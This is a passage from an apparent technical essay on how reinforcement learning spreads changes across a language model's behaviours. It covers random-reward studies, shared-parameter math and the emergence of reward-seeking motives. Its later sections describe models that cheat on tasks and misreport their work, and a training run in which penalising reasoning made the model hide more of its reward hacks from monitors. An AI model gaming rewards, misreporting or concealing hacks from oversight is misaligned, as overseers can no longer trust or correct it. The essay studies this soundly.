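Such choices can also offset one another. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) tested a KL penalty of 1, far above the more usual 0.04, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Runs with both changes needed about as many successful groups of rollouts as runs with neither.

### Training on random rewards

Random rewards nearly isolate the effects of the rest of the training algorithm. If a coin toss decides each reward, the expected reward is 0.5 whatever the model does, so the exact reward gradient is zero and every disposition is reward-orthogonal. Any change in the model must then come from chance or from the other parts of training.

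In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's specialised mathematics model, with rewards decided by coin toss. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Training with correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points.

Much of the gain came from the model writing Python code more often. Before training, 65% of its answers included code, although it had no way to run it. Those answers were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest. Random-reward training raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. If accuracy had stayed the same for answers with code and for those without, that shift would have raised overall accuracy to about 59%, accounting for roughly half of the total gain.

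The researchers also encouraged the habit directly by making the model begin each answer with a sentence about using Python, which raised accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%. In most of the Llama and OLMo models they tested, random rewards brought little improvement or made performance worse.

Shao and colleagues proposed clipping as the cause. Without clipping, a random reward is as likely to penalise a habit as to reinforce it, and the average update is zero. Clipping's upper limit holds back unlikely tokens more than likely ones, so an already common habit can become more common. When they removed the effect of clipping in three different ways, the reliable improvement disappeared, although individual runs still improved or worsened by chance. They left the exact mechanism open in the first version of the paper, but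 named clipping as the explanation in the 2026 revision.

Work by Oertell, Zhan and colleagues partly supports this. They trained models from the same family on random rewards, and accuracy stayed flat with two algorithms that follow the policy gradient or natural gradient more closely than PPO and GRPO do. PPO and GRPO changed accuracy considerably, but GRPO raised it in one run and lowered it in another. In a much simpler problem with two equally good choices, GRPO favoured whichever was more likely at the start, while the plain policy gradient favoured neither.

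Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) obtained a different result with the same Qwen model in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. Accuracy often improved without clipping and could decline with it. Clipping was triggered on at most 0.2% of tokens, which they argue is too few to provide a useful learning signal. It lowered the policy's entropy, but accuracy did not reliably rise when entropy fell.

Their own explanation is that strong models are harmed less when random rewards penalise correct answers and reinforce wrong ones. They calculate that if $n$ of the $G$ answers in a group are correct, random rewards reduce the correct answers' total advantage by an average of $n(G-n)/G$, before division by the standard deviation. This loss is smaller when nearly all the answers are correct. However, it equals the total advantage they would have received from true rewards, so the average advantage of correct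 answers under random rewards is zero however strong the model is. The calculation helps to explain why training is steadier for strong models, but not why they should improve on average.

Memorised test questions are another possible explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable rewards, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer, clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) adds that an unsuitable prompt format probably lowered the Qwen model's starting score. Part of the gain might therefore come from the model overcoming that handicap. The review calls the question open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

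Memorisation can't explain all the results, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found large gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. They tested OLMo-2 at twelve points in the later part of its pretraining. Random rewards changed its average accuracy by between −11.8 and +26.8 percentage points, depending on the starting point. In the best case, four of eight runs rose from 13.5% to between 59% and 77.5%, and the other four gained much less. This spread between runs suggests that drift plays a large part, even if something else makes gains more likely in some models.

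The same researchers then trained an earlier and a later version of the model on identical rollouts with identical random rewards. When the rollouts came from the later version, the earlier version gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7. The sampled tokens and their rewards were the same, so the difference must lie in how each model's parameters responded to them.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the arithmetic questions in training with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. In the runs with the instruction, the model got better at problems it had never seen in training, although the training prompts contained no solvable problem and the rewards contained no information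 about correct answers.

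## How does training on one behaviour change another through shared parameters?

A language model uses many of the same parameters to do algebra and to warn about bleach, so training on one can change the other. For a small training step, a short calculation gives the size of the change.

Suppose the model has sampled outputs $y_1, \dots, y_N$ for prompts $x_1, \dots, x_N$, with advantages $A_1, \dots, A_N$. A plain policy-gradient step changes the parameters by

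$$\Delta\theta = \eta \sum_i A_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Now take any other output $y'$ in any context $x'$. To first order, its log-probability changes by its own gradient times the change in the parameters:

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x') \approx \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x') \cdot \Delta\theta$$

Substituting the first line into the second gives

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x') \approx \eta \sum_i A_i\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x') \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

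Each sampled output $y_i$ contributes its advantage times an inner product that measures how similarly the network treats $y_i$ and $y'$. If the inner product is positive, rewarding $y_i$ makes $y'$ more likely and penalising $y_i$ makes $y'$ less likely. A negative inner product reverses these effects. Averaged over enough rollouts, the advantage-weighted gradients approach the gradient of expected reward, so the sum approaches the inner product that defined reward-orthogonality.

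*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) derives a version for GRPO in which every sampled token contributes its own term. Adam's rescaling changes $\Delta\theta$, but the second formula still holds for any small step.

In a table, two outputs in different contexts share no parameters, so their inner product is zero. Outputs in the same context do affect each other. In the earlier example with outputs A, B, C and D, the formula predicts that the unsampled output D loses 5% of its probability. D actually lost 6%, and the difference comes from the higher-order terms that the formula leaves out.

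### An example with two features

The simplest model with shared parameters describes each context by a list of features. Suppose the log-odds of taking some shortcut, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, are a weighted sum of two features. The first might indicate that a program will check the work, and the second that a person will rely on it. The training context has features (1, 0), and a context that never appears in training has features (0.2, 0.98).

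The gradient of the log-odds with respect to the weights is the list of features itself, so every training step moves the weights along (1, 0). If training raises the log-odds by 3 in the training context, the first weight has risen by 3 and the second hasn't changed. In the unseen context, the log-odds rise by

$$0.2 \times 3 + 0.98 \times 0 = 0.6$$

If the shortcut started at 5% in both contexts, it is now at 51% in training and about 8.8% in the unseen context. With features (0, 1), the unseen context would have no overlap with training and the shortcut would stay at 5%. With features (−0.2, 0.98), it would fall to 2.8%.

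The rise of 3 might consist of 300 steps of 0.01 each. If the steps had gone up and down at random, they would typically have added up to about 0.17 in either direction, and the shortcut's probability in the unseen context would have moved only from 5% to about 5.2% or 4.8%. A small overlap therefore matters most when training keeps pushing in the same direction.

Reward also largely stops changing the model once it takes the shortcut 99% of the time, because most GRPO groups then have uniform rewards and contribute nothing to the policy gradient. Going from 5% to 99% raises the log-odds by about 7.5, which would bring the shortcut to 19% in the unseen context.

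### What makes two situations similar to a network?

Nobody writes down the features of a language model by hand, but its last layer shows what the overlap depends on. The network turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, the hidden state $h$, and the last layer computes the logits from it. For the parameters of that layer, the inner product for two tokens $y$ and $y'$ is

$$\big[(e_{y'} - \pi') \cdot (e_y - \pi)\big] \times (h' \cdot h)$$

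where $\pi$ and $\pi'$ are the lists of next-token probabilities in the two contexts, and $e_y$ is a list with a 1 for token $y$ and 0 for every other token. Ren uses this product as a cheap approximation to the inner product for the whole network.

The first factor depends on the tokens, and the second is large when the two hidden states point the same way. Suppose two contexts have the same next-token probabilities, with "Careful" and "Therefore" at 10% each and the rest spread thinly over thousands of tokens. The first factor is then about 0.82 when the token is "Careful" in both contexts, and about −0.18 when it is "Careful" in one and "Therefore" in the other. If the hidden states are also similar, rewarding "Therefore" in one context, such as an algebra problem, makes "Therefore" more likely and "Careful" less likely in the other. With shared parameters, rewarding one token can therefore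 lower the probability of others in contexts that training never visits, whereas in a table it affects only the row being trained.

Ren illustrates the effect of similarity with a network that recognises handwritten digits. Training it on one image of a 4 made it more likely to answer "4" when shown a 9, which looks similar, but hardly affected its answers for a 0. In an earlier paper on language models, *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2025) suggest that this kind of influence explains some hallucinations, in which a fine-tuned model answers one question with phrases or facts from the answer to another.

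Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested whether narrow training spreads more to prompts that are similar to the training data. They fine-tuned several models on harmful examples, such as insecure code or bad medical advice. They then took 822 unrelated prompts and measured how far the original models' internal activity for each prompt was from the average for the training data. The closer a prompt was to the training data in the original model, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data set, compared with −0.07 for the original models. These figures use averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so a single prompt's outcome is harder to predict. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also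 found that a model's activity before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores afterwards.

Format mattered as well as subject. When Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, without changing the content, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average. Their training was supervised and they measured distances between activations, so the exact figures don't carry over to reinforcement learning or to gradients. But the result fits the formula, and it suggests that training on a wordy problem about a painter on a ladder is more likely to affect the warning about bleach than training on a page of equations.

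### When improving one behaviour weakens another

Researchers studied negative overlap in small reinforcement-learning problems before they studied it in language models. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, defined interference between two tasks as the cosine of their gradients, which is the inner product divided by the lengths of the two gradients. Their smallest example has two contexts and two actions. Action 1 is right in the first context and action 2 is right in the second. Each context has a parameter of its own, and both use a third parameter, a bias towards one action everywhere. The gradients for the two contexts point along (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, −1), so their cosine is

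$$\frac{-1}{\sqrt 2 \times \sqrt 2} = -\frac{1}{2}$$

Without the shared bias, the policy is a table and the cosine is zero.

Suppose the policy is right 50% of the time in the first context and 10% of the time in the second. If it trains only on the first, its accuracy rises there by 0.125 per unit of training and falls in the second by 0.0225. If it trains on both, its accuracy in the second still falls, by 0.006 per unit. On-policy training has few correct answers to reinforce in the second context, so their effect is outweighed by the effect of training on the first context through the shared bias. Supervised training on the right answers has the same gradient cosine of −1/2, but from this starting point it would raise accuracy in both contexts.

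Because parameters are shared, training can also lower the probability of the output it is meant to promote. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. In one experiment, they trained a 1-billion-parameter model to prefer "No" to "Never" on a single prompt. The probability of "No" fell from 85% to as little as 1%, while "Yes" became much more likely.

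A toy example with two-dimensional token vectors shows how this can happen. Let "No" be (2, 0), "Never" be (3, 1) and "Yes" be (−2, 0), and let a token's logit be the inner product of its vector with the hidden state. Training moves the hidden state towards "No" and away from "Never", in the direction (2, 0) − (3, 1) = (−1, −1). A step of size 1 changes the three logits as follows:

| Token | Change in logit |
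|---|---|
| No | −2 |
| Never | −4 |
| Yes | +2 |

Training widened the gap between "No" and "Never" by 2, as required, but "Yes" gained the most. "No" and "Never" are so similar that moving away from one also means moving away from the other.

The same effect undid some of a model's safety training. When Razin and colleagues used preference training to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the training pairs whose two answers had the most similar hidden states prevented the fall.

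GRPO also lowers the probability of wrong answers that closely resemble right ones, which can hold back the right ones too. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) found that the probability of correct answers often rose very little and sometimes fell. Ren's thesis gives an example in which a model must count the odd prime numbers below 30. A wrong answer lists the primes correctly and then miscounts them, and GRPO penalises the correct list along with the mistake. Ren tested the effect of these penalties on 40 problems with eight answers each, using a single large update. For most problems, the right answers gained more probability when the update ignored the wrong ones.

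Ignoring wrong answers throughout training isn't a good remedy, however. On a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, it lowered the average score on five benchmarks from 41.1% to 39.8%. Reducing the penalty only on tokens whose estimated overlap was harmful raised the average to 41.9%. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) reports the same problem in models that use search tools. It finds that the harm increases when the model assigns the wrong answers low probability or represents them much like the right ones.

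### The direction of reinforcement-learning updates

GRPO's group comparison removes one source of overlap. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so any part of the gradient that all the rollouts share cancels. If two rollouts have gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1) and advantages of +1 and −1, the update is (0, 2). Supervised training on the first rollout would use its whole gradient, (10, 1). GRPO therefore affects other behaviours only through the differences between the better and worse rollouts.

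Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, use this cancellation to explain why reinforcement learning disturbs other tasks less than supervised fine-tuning does. They trained separate copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science, logic and programming. The parameter changes from GRPO on different tasks had an average cosine similarity of about 0.00001, compared with 0.1 or more for supervised fine-tuning. Two random directions in 1.5 billion dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.00003, so the GRPO updates were no more alike than chance would predict. They were also more than 200 times smaller than the supervised updates.

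It would be natural to conclude that training on one task left the others alone, but it didn't.

| Training | Science accuracy | Logic accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.9% | 31.0% |
| Mathematics, supervised | 28.0% | 15.0% |
| Mathematics, GRPO | 42.5% | 33.0% |

GRPO raised accuracy by an average of 2.3 percentage points across all the tasks that a model hadn't trained on. Most of the changes were gains, but updates to shared parameters could also spread an unwanted habit from one task to another.

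Part of the explanation may be that the cosine between two whole updates poorly measures how much training on one task helps the other. Suppose two updates contain the same useful change, plus independent noise that is 100 times as large. Their cosine would be only about 0.0001, although each update contains everything useful in the other. To find out whether algebra training affects a disposition, a researcher needs the inner product of the algebra update with the gradient for that disposition.

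Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, examined 13 models and 10 training algorithms. For each weight matrix, they split the total change from training into components of the form $\sigma u v^\top$, where $\sigma$ is the component's size and $u$ and $v$ are its output and input directions. They kept only the largest component and scaled it up to the size of the full change. Models changed only by these components reached an average of 99.17% of the fully trained models' reasoning performance.

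Cai and colleagues describe this as recovering over 99% of the gains, but much of their evidence compares accuracies, which is an easier standard to meet. If training raised accuracy from 50% to 60%, a model with 99% of the final accuracy would score 59.4% and recover only 94% of the gain. The concentration is still striking, and it did not occur in supervised fine-tuning or distillation.

The form of the component shows how such an update reaches an unseen context. For an internal state $h$, it changes the layer's output by

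$$\sigma\, u\, (v \cdot h)$$

Training pushes every context in the same direction, $u$, in proportion to how much of $v$ its internal state contains. As in the two-feature example, a context with a fifth as much of $v$ as another gets a fifth of the push, whether or not it appeared in training.

The dominant component also grew almost linearly during training, so the training steps mostly reinforced one another. Cai and colleagues could predict its later state from early checkpoints with an average error below 5%. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that token log-probabilities also change roughly linearly. The pattern may not be universal. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) notes that the dominant direction may rotate during training and cites work arguing that its growth need not be linear.

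These experiments measured reasoning, so they are limited evidence about dispositions. The smaller components add little to mathematics scores, but they could still change how a model warns people, and a mathematics benchmark wouldn't detect that. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) also reports that, unlike supervised models, models trained by reinforcement learning don't converge on shared principal directions. An indirect effect seen in one model might therefore be absent or reversed in another.

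*The Path Not Taken* (2025) offers a reason why reinforcement learning might leave much of a model's earlier behaviour intact. It finds that reinforcement learning mostly avoids the principal directions of the pretrained weights, while supervised fine-tuning targets and distorts them. Disrupting the structure of the pretrained weights made this pattern disappear, so the pattern seems to depend on that structure.

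### Predicting which goals an agent will pursue

If overlap determines how training spreads, we should be able to predict an agent's behaviour in new situations from its training history. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with small agents in mazes. They used PPO to train each agent to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. They then trained most of the agents in a second stage with a different goal. The main comparison covered 108 agents.

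The researchers tested every agent in 276 environments, each with a different pair of objects, and recorded which object it reached first. Nothing in training had rewarded a choice between two such objects, but the agents' choices were fairly consistent. For about 90% of pairs, a single score for each object, like a chess rating, correctly predicted which one an agent would choose more often. Shape usually affected these choices more than colour.

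Brown and Young simulated training to predict the choices, using only ten adjustable values instead of the network's 4.8 million parameters. In their model, training on one goal raises the value of another object in proportion to an inner product of the two objects' features. This inner product weights some features more than others and allows one feature to be partly confused with another.

In a simplified version with equal weights and no confusion, suppose training stops when the goal's features have a total value of 1.

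| Feature | After training on a red cross | After further training on a black cross |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cross | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Black | 0 | 0.25 |

At the start of the second stage, the black cross already has a value of 0.5 because of its shape. Training divides the remaining 0.5 between "black" and "cross". "Red" keeps its value because no red object appears in the second stage. "Black" ends at 0.25, half of what it would have reached if the agent had trained only on the black cross.

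The real agents showed all three patterns. They kept valuing features from the first stage even when the second goal lacked them, valued repeated features more strongly, and learned to value a new feature less when it was paired with a repeated one. The persistence of "red" is a small example of a disposition surviving a training stage in which it had no opportunity to appear.

The full model used one set of 57 settings for 298 agents, including some that had trained with distracting objects in the maze. When fitted only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two stages. It did better than a model that considered only the most recent goal, but just slightly better than one that ignored the order of the stages, so order had a modest effect overall.

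Brown and Young used one type of image-processing network and trained each agent only once. They also chose objects whose features are easy to list. Doing the same for a language model would require a list of the features its dispositions depend on, and nobody has one.

### Where the first-order picture fails

The formula describes one small step from the current parameters, but a training run takes thousands of steps. Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) show how much this can matter in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*. They used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter model on programming, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, in that order. Its mathematics score was 66.5 after the mathematics stage, 59.9 after question answering, and 57.7 after creative writing. But when they trained on all four subjects together, the cosine between the mathematics and question-answering gradients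 stayed close to zero throughout.

Write $L$ for the loss on mathematics, $g$ for its gradient after the mathematics stage, and $\delta$ for the total change in the parameters during the later stages. Ding and colleagues split the damage exactly into two terms:

$$\Delta L = g \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top \bar H\, \delta$$

The first term is the first-order prediction. The second depends on $\bar H$, the average curvature of the loss along the path, which describes how quickly the gradient changes. At the end of successful mathematics training, no small change would help much, so the gradient is close to zero. The first-order prediction is then close to zero in every direction, and most of the damage can come from curvature.

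Suppose the loss is $50d^2$, where $d$ is the distance from the best setting of one parameter. A step of 0.001 away from that setting adds only 0.00005 to the loss, but a hundred such steps in the same direction add 0.5, which is 10,000 times as much. The gradient is zero at the best setting, so measuring it only at the start would suggest that the parameter could move freely. Recalculating it after every step would show the growing damage. Similarly, a disposition that pretraining has brought close to its peak can be reward-orthogonal at the start of a run and still decline, because any sizeable move away from the peak weakens it.

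The cosine similarity between two tasks' gradients over the whole model can also hide local conflicts. Ding and colleagues found that the gradients for mathematics and question answering consistently opposed each other in some parts of the network and agreed in others. These effects cancel to first order under a plain gradient step, but they may not under Adam, which rescales each parameter's update.

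The model also used many of the same neurons for mathematics and question answering, even though training on the two subjects changed mostly different ones. For each subject, Ding and colleagues identified the 10% of neurons that were most active and the 10% that training changed most. They measured the overlap between two subjects by dividing the number of neurons in both subjects' groups by the number in either. The overlap was 0.52 for the neurons most active in mathematics and question answering, but below 0.19 for the most changed neurons in every pair of subjects. Training on question answering could therefore affect mathematics by changing a neuron that the model uses for mathematics, even if training on mathematics had not changed that neuron.

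To test this account, the researchers reversed a part of the question-answering update selected for its likely effect on mathematics. With a budget of 9.8%, this recovered 57.4% of the lost accuracy without further training. The mathematics loss also curved four to seven times as sharply in the selected direction as in comparable random directions.

The overlap can also change. The two-feature example held the features fixed, but a deep network learns its features, so training on one task can alter how it represents another. Ren acknowledges that the neglected higher-order terms can matter over a long run. If the unseen context's first feature grew from 0.2 to 0.6 during training, the same rise of 3 in the first weight would add 1.8 to the log-odds instead of 0.6. The shortcut's probability in that context would then end at about 24% instead of 8.8%.

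## Can training change a disposition that is active but not visible in the output?

A disposition can help to produce a rollout without leaving any recognisable trace in it. Suppose the concern for people that makes a model warn about bleach also makes it check its algebra, because someone may rely on the answer. The text would then contain equations and a check of them, but no mention of people. Anyone searching the 416,000 pages for signs of concern would find none and call the disposition unexpressed, although it had influenced every page. The argument that a disposition survives training therefore requires it to be absent both from the text and from the computation that produces the text.

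### How the gradient reaches an unstated motive

When an algorithm reinforces a token, it calculates how every parameter contributed to that token's probability. The calculation runs backwards through the whole network, including any internal activity that never becomes text.

A small example shows what this does to two opposing motives. Let $p$ be the probability that the model checks its working, and let

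$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = w_1 h_1 + w_2 h_2$$

Here $h_1$ is how active the concern for people is in this context, and $h_2$ is how active a preference for short answers is. The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ link each motive to the choice. If both motives have an activity of 1 and the weights are +1 and −1, their effects cancel and the model checks half the time.

If the model checks and the rollout has advantage $A$, a step of size $\eta$ changes each link by

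$$\Delta w_i = \eta A\,(1-p)\,h_i$$

With $A = 1$ and $\eta = 0.2$, both links rise by 0.1, to +1.1 and −0.9. Concern now has a stronger effect towards checking, and the preference for brevity has a weaker effect against it, so the probability of checking rises to 55%. If checking had led to a wrong answer with a negative advantage, both links would have fallen.

The same step also alters the earlier layers that compute $h_1$ and $h_2$. The gradient for each activity is $A(1-p)\,w_i$, which is positive for concern and negative for brevity, so the step tends to make concern more active and the preference for brevity less active. This matters more for the bleach example than the change to $w_1$, which affects only whether the model checks its working. If the same layers compute concern in other contexts, the model may now be more concerned when a user mentions bleach and ammonia.

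A motive can even gain influence by being active when a behaviour is rewarded. If concern had an activity of 1 but no link to checking, the first step would leave its activity unchanged and give it a link of about +0.15. The link would grow by more than 0.1 because the model would initially check only 27% of the time, which makes $1-p$ larger. Later steps could then strengthen the concern itself. Soubki and colleagues observed changes of this kind in a real model when they measured its internal features during GRPO. The same text came to activate some features more or less than before.

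### Reward as a reinforcer of computations

In a 2022 essay on why reward is not the optimisation target, Alex Turner argued that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and that nothing in this process requires the agent to want reward. In Turner's example, a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The button press reinforces whatever the network was computing at the time, perhaps a rule that links the sight of rubbish to a grasping movement. Even if the robot later works out that the button causes the reinforcement, it has no particular reason to press the button itself, because no thought about the button has ever come before a reward.

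Turner's argument applies the argument about unsampled behaviour to thoughts, and it has the same limitation. If a thought about the button occurs before a successful action and contributes to it, training strengthens that thought like any other. Turner's argument therefore shows that reward need not become the goal, but it doesn't rule out the possibility.

The behavioural selection model builds on this to predict what training will produce. Its basic unit is the cognitive pattern, "a computation within the AI that influences the AI's actions" (quoted in Betley, 2026, *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*). A pattern's influence is how differently the AI would act without it. Each pattern starts with some weight from earlier training and gains influence when training reinforces the actions it causes. Betley recommends this vocabulary because it may describe training more accurately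 than the usual terms.

The effect of training on a motive depends on which actions the motive leads to and whether those actions cause training to strengthen it. Suppose a coding model wants a high number to appear in the training logs. If it can raise that number only by passing the tests, it passes them and earns reward, and training strengthens the motive. If it can edit the log file without affecting the reward used for training, it may do that instead, and training doesn't strengthen the motive. Whether training strengthens a motive can therefore depend on what the model is able to do.

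Three different kinds of model could earn the maximum reward. The first has reward as its goal. The second has other long-term goals and earns reward so that those goals survive into deployment. The third has a set of narrow motives, such as passing tests in programming tasks and sounding polite in conversations, that together happen to cover everything the developers reward. Rewards can't distinguish between the three while they behave the same way.

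In the model's comparison with Bayesian inference, the starting weights are the prior and reinforcement is the evidence. Motives that lead to the same actions are like hypotheses that predict the same data, so which one training favours depends on the prior, apart from drift and the softmax gradient's tendency to favour whatever is already common. But people disagree about the prior. There are many possible long-term goals and only one goal of getting reward, which favours long-term goals. Reasoning from a distant goal to the next action takes extra steps, which favours reward-seeking, and narrow habits are faster still. Pretraining may instead favour ordinary human motives, including the ones developers intend, because it makes them easy to imitate.

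Flaws in the reward put the intended motives at a disadvantage. If a model can get more reward by disobeying an instruction than by following it, training favours whatever makes it disobey. How much this matters depends on how long training continues, because training may end while the model is still well short of the maximum reward.

### *Physics of RL*, step by step

The equations behind *Physics of RL* show why more varied training might favour reward-seeking over narrow habits. Let $p$ be the share of rollouts with reward-seeking reasoning, $x$ their success rate, and $y$ the success rate of the rest, which rely on a local habit suited to that one kind of task. The expected reward in one training environment is then

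$$J = p\,x + (1-p)\,y$$

All three quantities can change. Following the gradient of $J$ gives equations of the kind the essay uses:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p}{1-p} = p(1-p)(x-y)$$

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{x}{1-x} = a\,p\,x(1-x) \qquad\qquad \frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{y}{1-y} = b\,(1-p)\,y(1-y)$$

Reward-seeking becomes more common as long as it succeeds more often than the local habit. Each approach also improves in proportion to how often the model uses it. The constants $a$ and $b$, which the essay calls learnabilities, describe how quickly each approach improves.

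Suppose the model seeks reward in 1% of rollouts and succeeds in 60% of those, while its local habit succeeds 30% of the time, and both learnabilities are 1. The log-odds of seeking reward rise at a rate of only 0.003, because the model so rarely tries it. The log-odds of the habit succeeding rise at 0.21, about 70 times as fast. By the time the habit succeeds 60% of the time, reward-seeking has grown from 1% to only 1.01% of rollouts and no longer has an advantage.

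In a single environment, then, reward-seeking must either start far ahead of a local habit that is slow to catch up, or start level with it and improve quickly enough to pull ahead.

Transfer between environments changes the result. Suppose the model trains in 1,000 environments that all start with these numbers. Whenever training shifts the log-odds of reward-seeking in one environment, it shifts them by a quarter as much in each of the others. Local habits don't transfer, since knowing how to sort a list doesn't help with customer complaints. In every environment, the rate for reward-seeking is now multiplied by

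$$1 + 999 \times 0.25 \approx 251$$

which raises it from 0.003 to about 0.75, while the local habit still improves at 0.21. Reward-seeking now passes 90% of rollouts before the local habits catch up. It has no greater advantage in any one environment than before, but it benefits from practice in all of them.

The result depends on the difference in transfer. If everything transferred equally well, all the rates would rise by the same factor, and the 1,000 identical environments would lead to the same outcome as the single one, only faster. In the essay's simulations, the environments differ in difficulty, and similar ones share more of what the model learns. Greater variety still favoured reward-seeking in these simulations, as long as reward-seeking gave an advantage on average and transferred no worse than direct skills.

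The equations don't require the model to write its reasoning down, so they would apply equally to an unstated motive, as long as it affected the model's success and carried over from one task to the next.

*Physics of RL* lists several assumptions that are probably wrong. It treats every rollout as wholly reward-seeking or not, adds up the transfer from different environments, and assumes that getting better at a task directly does nothing for the reward-seeking approach. Dropping the last assumption would favour reward-seeking, because a model that thinks about reward could also draw on its local skills. A commenter points out that the equations have no term for the effort of reasoning about reward. That effort should count against reward-seeking in a task that a simple habit can handle, but a single general skill might be easier to learn than a thousand local ones.

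Another commenter observes that arithmetic also transfers well and has nothing to do with seeking reward. The toy model gives a reason to expect varied training to favour general patterns, but reward-seeking is only one of them. Others include careful checking and perhaps concern for whoever will use the answer.

The essay proposes building small test cases to check which parts of the theory hold. Researchers could fine-tune language models so that reasoning about reward gives a known advantage, train them on one environment at a time, and measure how much carries over to the others. They could then test whether training on many environments together makes reward-seeking dominant from a lower starting rate. Apollo Research's Trait Selection Decomposition has since provided a more general way to measure such pressures.

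### Are motives anything more than descriptions?

All of this assumes that a model has something like a motive. A sceptic can reply that motives are only descriptions people give of patterns of action. On this view, the model has a habit of checking its algebra and a separate habit of warning people about bleach, and "concern" is just a name for the two. Training that rewards checking would then have no shared motive to strengthen.

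*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* takes the objection seriously. It defines motivations as high-level features inside the network that describe the character producing the text more than the situation, and that affect behaviour in new situations. It does not claim that models feel anything. Its evidence comes from experiments in which models learned similar behaviour in training but generalised differently. For example, training on insecure code produces little general misalignment if the requests present the code as educational. In reinforcement learning, prompts that change how a model understands its own cheating can change its behaviour elsewhere, even when it cheats just as much in training. Training only on correct outcomes can still increase cheating if the reasoning that led to them dwells on exploits.

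These results count against the idea that only the action matters. They don't prove that the other factor is motive, and the essay acknowledges that none of them isolates motive. In the experiment with educational requests, for instance, the prompts differed as well. The model could have learned to write insecure code when a teacher asks for it, which would also prevent the behaviour from spreading to other situations.

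The argument from gradients requires only that one computation contribute to several kinds of action, not that the model have a motive in the human sense. The behavioural selection model similarly uses "motivation" to predict what a model will do, without claiming that the network contains a part that corresponds to a belief or a desire. The sceptic could still be right about any particular case. If checking and warning depend on separate computations, there is no single concern for people in the algebra example, and rewarding the checking would affect the warnings only through other kinds of overlap.

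Reading a model's reasoning often doesn't settle whether a disposition is active. *why do models task game*, a study that focuses on DeepSeek v4 Pro, describes models that misreport their work. Their written reasoning often contains no plan to deceive, only a remark that it is time to summarise. The study leaves open whether the misreporting reflects an intention to deceive or a habit that results in deception. Across many models, those that cheated more on long tasks also tended to invent more answers to impossible questions, such as ones about a nonexistent software tool. One underlying tendency might explain both, but so might the priorities of the companies that trained the models.

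### When a penalty falls on the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text, called the chain of thought, for signs of bad intentions. Developers may be tempted to penalise those signs. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google did this by accident. A penalty meant for reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn a good score without doing the task as intended, also fell on the model's written reasoning.

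Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results, and Cheng (2026) quotes them in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and not part of any production model.

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the model didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

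The model talked about shortcuts much less while apparently taking more of them. If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. The hacks it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46, and those it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Most of the decline in hacking-related terms must then have come from the model using fewer of them per rollout, or using them less when it wasn't hacking.

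In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, such terms stayed about as common throughout, so the penalty probably caused the decline. The comparison is weaker evidence about what caused the rise in hacking, which could have happened without any penalty because hacks earned reward.

Penalizing a model for discussing its hacks can leave the hacking itself in place. Suppose half the rollouts are honest attempts that earn an average reward of 0.5, 44% are hacks that the model discusses, and 6% are silent hacks. Both kinds of hack earn 1, but the discussed hacks also receive a penalty.

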